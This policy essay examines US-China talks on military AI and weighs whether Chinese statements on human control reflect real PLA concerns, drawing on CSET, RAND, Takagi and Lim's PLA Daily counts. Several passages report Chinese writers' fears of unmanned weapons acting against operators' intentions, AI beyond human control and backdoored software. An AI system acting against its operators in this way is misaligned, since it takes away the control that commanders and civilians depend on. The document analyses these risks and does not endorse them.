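The two governments described this agreement somewhat differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua continued to call it AI. More importantly, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese drone that fired without permission might qualify, or the channel might be meant for civilian systems.

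Economic officials have been the most visible participants in the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel for the United States, and Global Times mentions no PLA officers in its report on the session at the trade talks. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two countries would use a new dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and create a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those subjects matter to armed forces, but civilian agencies and AI companies could discuss them without military officers present.

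The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond nuclear weapons, and Xi has now personally endorsed a version of what the ministry has been saying.

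Bessent's other remarks make the understanding sound narrower. He said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an operation and then lets drones choose every target would satisfy that last version, though perhaps not the first. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his words may be looser than what the leaders agreed. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

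The two militaries now meet regularly. On 2 and 3 November, their officers met in Washington for the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication. Senior Colonel Chen Xi, another spokesperson for the Chinese defence ministry, said they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) from 央广网, China National Radio's website. The working group is the obvious place to raise Allen's early-warning scenario, but Chen did not mention AI.

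A week after the summit, a journalist asked Chen whether China would welcome a visit by the US defense secretary. He replied that the two militaries were keeping up regular dialogue and that China was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus", according to a transcript on the state-run site Guangming Online (光明网, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). He did not say whether that consensus included the understanding on AI. Allen's claim that China refuses to talk about military AI is out of date for Xi. It may still be true of the PLA, since neither military has announced any discussion of AI between their officers this autumn, though they could have talked privately.

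## The view that the statements reflect real worries about military AI

By the time Jiang Bin warned reporters of "technological runaway" in March 2026, PLA officers and weapons engineers had spent years describing similar dangers to one another in Chinese specialist journals. For CSET's 2024 study, Sam Bresnick found 130 articles on AI and war from 2020 to 2022 in a Chinese academic database. He focused mainly on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using the technology.

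Authors from the PLA and its universities wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 listed no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the military, the defence industry or other state bodies. Bresnick thinks the authors are unlikely to have misled their colleagues on purpose, which makes the articles better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe than an answer to a journalist is.

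Many of these authors did not trust the AI of the time. They wrote that a neural network cannot explain its recommendations, so officers might ignore good advice, or rely on the machine too much and follow bad advice. An enemy could fool an image-recognition system with specially altered inputs. Autonomous weapons might kill civilians or fire on their own side. Some feared that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict, and most thought that new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races.

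Other complaints were about the PLA itself. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data exists only on paper. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting. Authors also complained of weak standards for testing intelligent weapons. Someone who only wanted to advertise Chinese restraint would have no reason to describe these problems.

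But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so the sample cannot show how common such worries are. Most of the authors still seemed to favour building the weapons. Bresnick reports that "at least one" explicitly urged caution in using military AI, which suggests that few did.

### How common the worries are

In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Jinghan Zeng searched the same database and found much less concern. He examined 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, and their authors overwhelmingly wanted China to move quickly on military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, among the few exceptions, warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

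The search terms may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Zeng selected articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Bresnick searched for AI alongside words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about strategic stability tend to study what could go wrong. The PLA evidently has both enthusiasts and worriers, but it is unclear from either study how many there are of each.

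More recent evidence comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 academic journals. Writers in these publications worried about scarce data, hidden backdoors in software, and AI systems that invent false information. Some feared "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the possibilities that the AI has picked out. However, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or about AI acting beyond human control, which is the danger that the ministry stresses.

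This is probably the best evidence against the view that the ministry is passing on the PLA's own worries. Wang and colleagues cannot say why the subject is missing. PLA researchers may not be interested in it, may discuss it only in secret journals, or may leave it to civilians. The choice of sources probably matters too, because many of the 16 journals are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer improving a missile's guidance has little reason to discuss how wars escalate. Wang and colleagues could also read only the abstracts of some articles, which might omit a brief warning.

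The missing warnings did appear in *PLA Daily* in 2023. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published that year, 132 of which dealt with military AI. He reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that many writers described unmanned weapons acting against their operators' intentions, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves too fast for political leaders. Some wanted to keep a human in the loop because AI has no ethics or empathy. The newspaper was still publishing such warnings in September 2026, when Xie wrote about the danger of out-of-control weapons.

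Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers but is betting on AI anyway, because it hopes to invent a new form of war that its enemies will have to react to. He counts 40 articles on military decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons, but gives no count of those that warn about the dangers.

Some of the worries may also come from American writing. Ninety of the 140 articles Zeng studied mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. The writers measure China's progress against it and treat it as a model to copy. Takagi notes that the warnings in *PLA Daily* resemble those in American articles. A Chinese officer who repeats an American list of risks may share the concern, or may just be keeping up with the literature. The complaints about paper records and missing combat data are more convincing evidence of real worry because they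 describe the PLA's own problems.

Zeng sees an opportunity in this, because if Chinese strategists copy American ideas, they might also copy good American practice on safety. But comparing China with the United States also makes them anxious about falling behind, which pushes them to build faster.

### Worries about nuclear weapons

Chinese experts have written in more detail about what could go wrong with AI in nuclear command. Su and Yuan (2023), then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collected many of their arguments in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Some experts warned that people would find it hard to intervene if an intelligent early-warning system raised a false alarm. Others feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide, or that an enemy would corrupt its training data. These experts were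 writing about much the same accident that Allen had wanted the Pentagon and the PLA to discuss.

Su and Yuan found a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist in strategic command, with humans making the final decision. Official Chinese papers did not yet say this explicitly about nuclear weapons, but a year later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. Expert writing may therefore sometimes indicate where Chinese policy is going, though Xi had his own reasons to agree.

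Not everyone in this literature objected to autonomy on principle. One text that Su and Yuan quote describes more autonomous nuclear launchers as technically achievable. The main obstacles it lists are reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust in the system. If the launchers worked well, law and morality might be the only obstacles left.

Yuan (2026) reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts also fear AI could help American surveillance find China's missile launchers on land and at sea, which would threaten China's ability to retaliate after an attack. This worry is probably sincere, since it concerns China's survival. It also gives Beijing a reason to want limits on American systems. But China could respond by hiding its launchers better or detecting attacks sooner, and AI might help with both, so the worry need not lead to Chinese restraint.

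### What *PLA Daily* tells its readers

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, has counted how often *PLA Daily* states the principle of human command, using more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. In 2018, 45 articles stated outright that the commander makes the final decision in operations that use AI. That number rose 3.4-fold to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or related terms rose 2.6-fold over the same period, from 967 to 2,513.

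The newspaper therefore kept stating the principle as its enthusiasm for AI grew. About one in 21 of its AI articles stated it in 2018, and about one in 16 did in 2025. However, articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase may come from more writing about command.

To count articles, Lim searched the full text of each one for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control, then looked for combinations of nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". He did not sort the articles by hand, so the count could include an article that only describes another country's rules, or miss one that makes the point in unusual words. Lim treats the numbers as a record of how often the newspaper uses certain language, not as a close reading of each article.

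He infers from them that the PLA is committed to the principle as an institution, but not that its officers sincerely believe it. Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorisation, so its articles show what the institution has repeatedly approved for more than eight years, not what an officer privately thinks. They are also evidence against the idea that China invented the principle to impress foreigners, because the newspaper is one of the main ways of reaching the whole PLA.

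The commitment still allows a good deal of autonomy. In some articles, commanders give machines limited freedom to act and keep the authority to intervene. This is close to the standard for an "acceptable" weapon in China's 2022 UN paper.

### Can AI make up for weak officers?

Bresnick and his CSET colleagues Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command. As Lim summarises their argument, the leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The PLA has also complained about its officers, using the phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises.

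Xi has also been removing senior commanders. In January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, Lim wrote, only two of the commission's seven members remained: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. Xi's distrust of his generals might well make software attractive to him.

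Lim replies that *PLA Daily* contains almost no support for replacing commanders with machines. Lim argues that if Xi is using AI to make up for the officers he has removed, he is imposing this on the PLA against its stated position.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The CSET analysts write about compensating for weak officers, and that need not mean taking away their authority. An officer could let software draft his plan, sign it, and remain in charge as *PLA Daily* demands. The danger is that he would sign whatever the software produced. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, argues that users must ask AI the right questions and understand its limits, because AI cannot take responsibility. An officer who struggles to plan an operation is poorly equipped to find the mistakes in a machine's plan. The PLA could therefore keep its rule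 that humans must be in control while its officers exercised less and less control in practice.

Lim also doubts that AI can fix the problem, because decision-support systems depend partly on reports from the same officers. If the purges make officers afraid to report bad news, the software will learn from false reports. Systems that use mainly sensor data, such as those that track submarines, are less exposed to this.

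*PLA Daily* often discusses data problems. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality or management of data, and others about fabricated data, but he found none that connected the purges to the data that military AI needs. PLA writers may not have noticed the connection, or they may be unable to print it. The commission clearly knows about false reporting, since it warned against "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary regulations of late 2025.

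### Commanders or the party

The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examined Chinese official, military and academic writing and found that it gives priority to human control led by the Communist Party. Lim's count seems to conflict with this finding. When writers in *PLA Daily* defend human command, they refer to commanders, battlefields and the chain of command well over 20 times as often as to party control.

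Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, which shows the arguments writers use but not their motives. The PLA belongs to the party, so an argument about commanders can also be political. An officer who defends the commander's authority, for example, may be protecting his profession from algorithms or from political interference.

Both findings can be right, because a writer need not mention the party each time if every commander already answers to it. Wang and colleagues similarly found no PLA articles devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may assume its AI already meets the party's requirements.

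If Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson are right, the party has a selfish reason to mean what the ministry says, because it relies on the army's obedience and would have much to lose from weapons that did not obey. But keeping weapons obedient to the party does not necessarily protect civilians. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also find that China uses ambiguity strategically, even though Chinese writers have real concerns about the ethics of military AI and actively debate them.

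### Whether worry leads to restraint

Published writing is an imperfect guide to what the PLA thinks. Bresnick acknowledges that Chinese authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove articles. Specialists may therefore be more worried than their journals suggest. They could also be less worried, if censors suppress calls to take people out of decisions because these contradict China's official position.

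Most of these authors also know little about secret programmes, and those who do could not write about them. They may be worrying about faults that PLA engineers have already fixed. Bresnick's articles are old by the standards of AI, and their complaints that AI cannot reason or handle abstract ideas are out of date. The shortage of realistic military data has lasted longer, since PLA researchers were still writing about it in 2025.

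Even sincere worry may not produce restraint, because an engineer who finds AI unreliable usually wants to improve it. The researchers in the RAND study proposed collecting more data, generating artificial data, and designing algorithms that need less data. Some authors in Bresnick's study worried that the radio links to unmanned vehicles were slow and easy to jam, so they proposed making the vehicles more autonomous, which would reduce human control.

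Worry about such faults is still a good reason to keep people in charge until engineers fix them. Several *PLA Daily* writers seem to see human control this way. Takagi cites the argument that humans will remain supreme on the battlefield until the "technological singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence. Other writers, for whom human control may only be temporary, expect AI to move in stages from advising commanders, to drafting whole operational plans, to dominating decisions in battle.

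Lim finds a more lasting argument in the same newspaper, whose writers say that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, however capable the algorithm. An army that accepted this would keep people in charge even if AI made fewer mistakes than they did, while an army worried only about reliability would then have no reason to.
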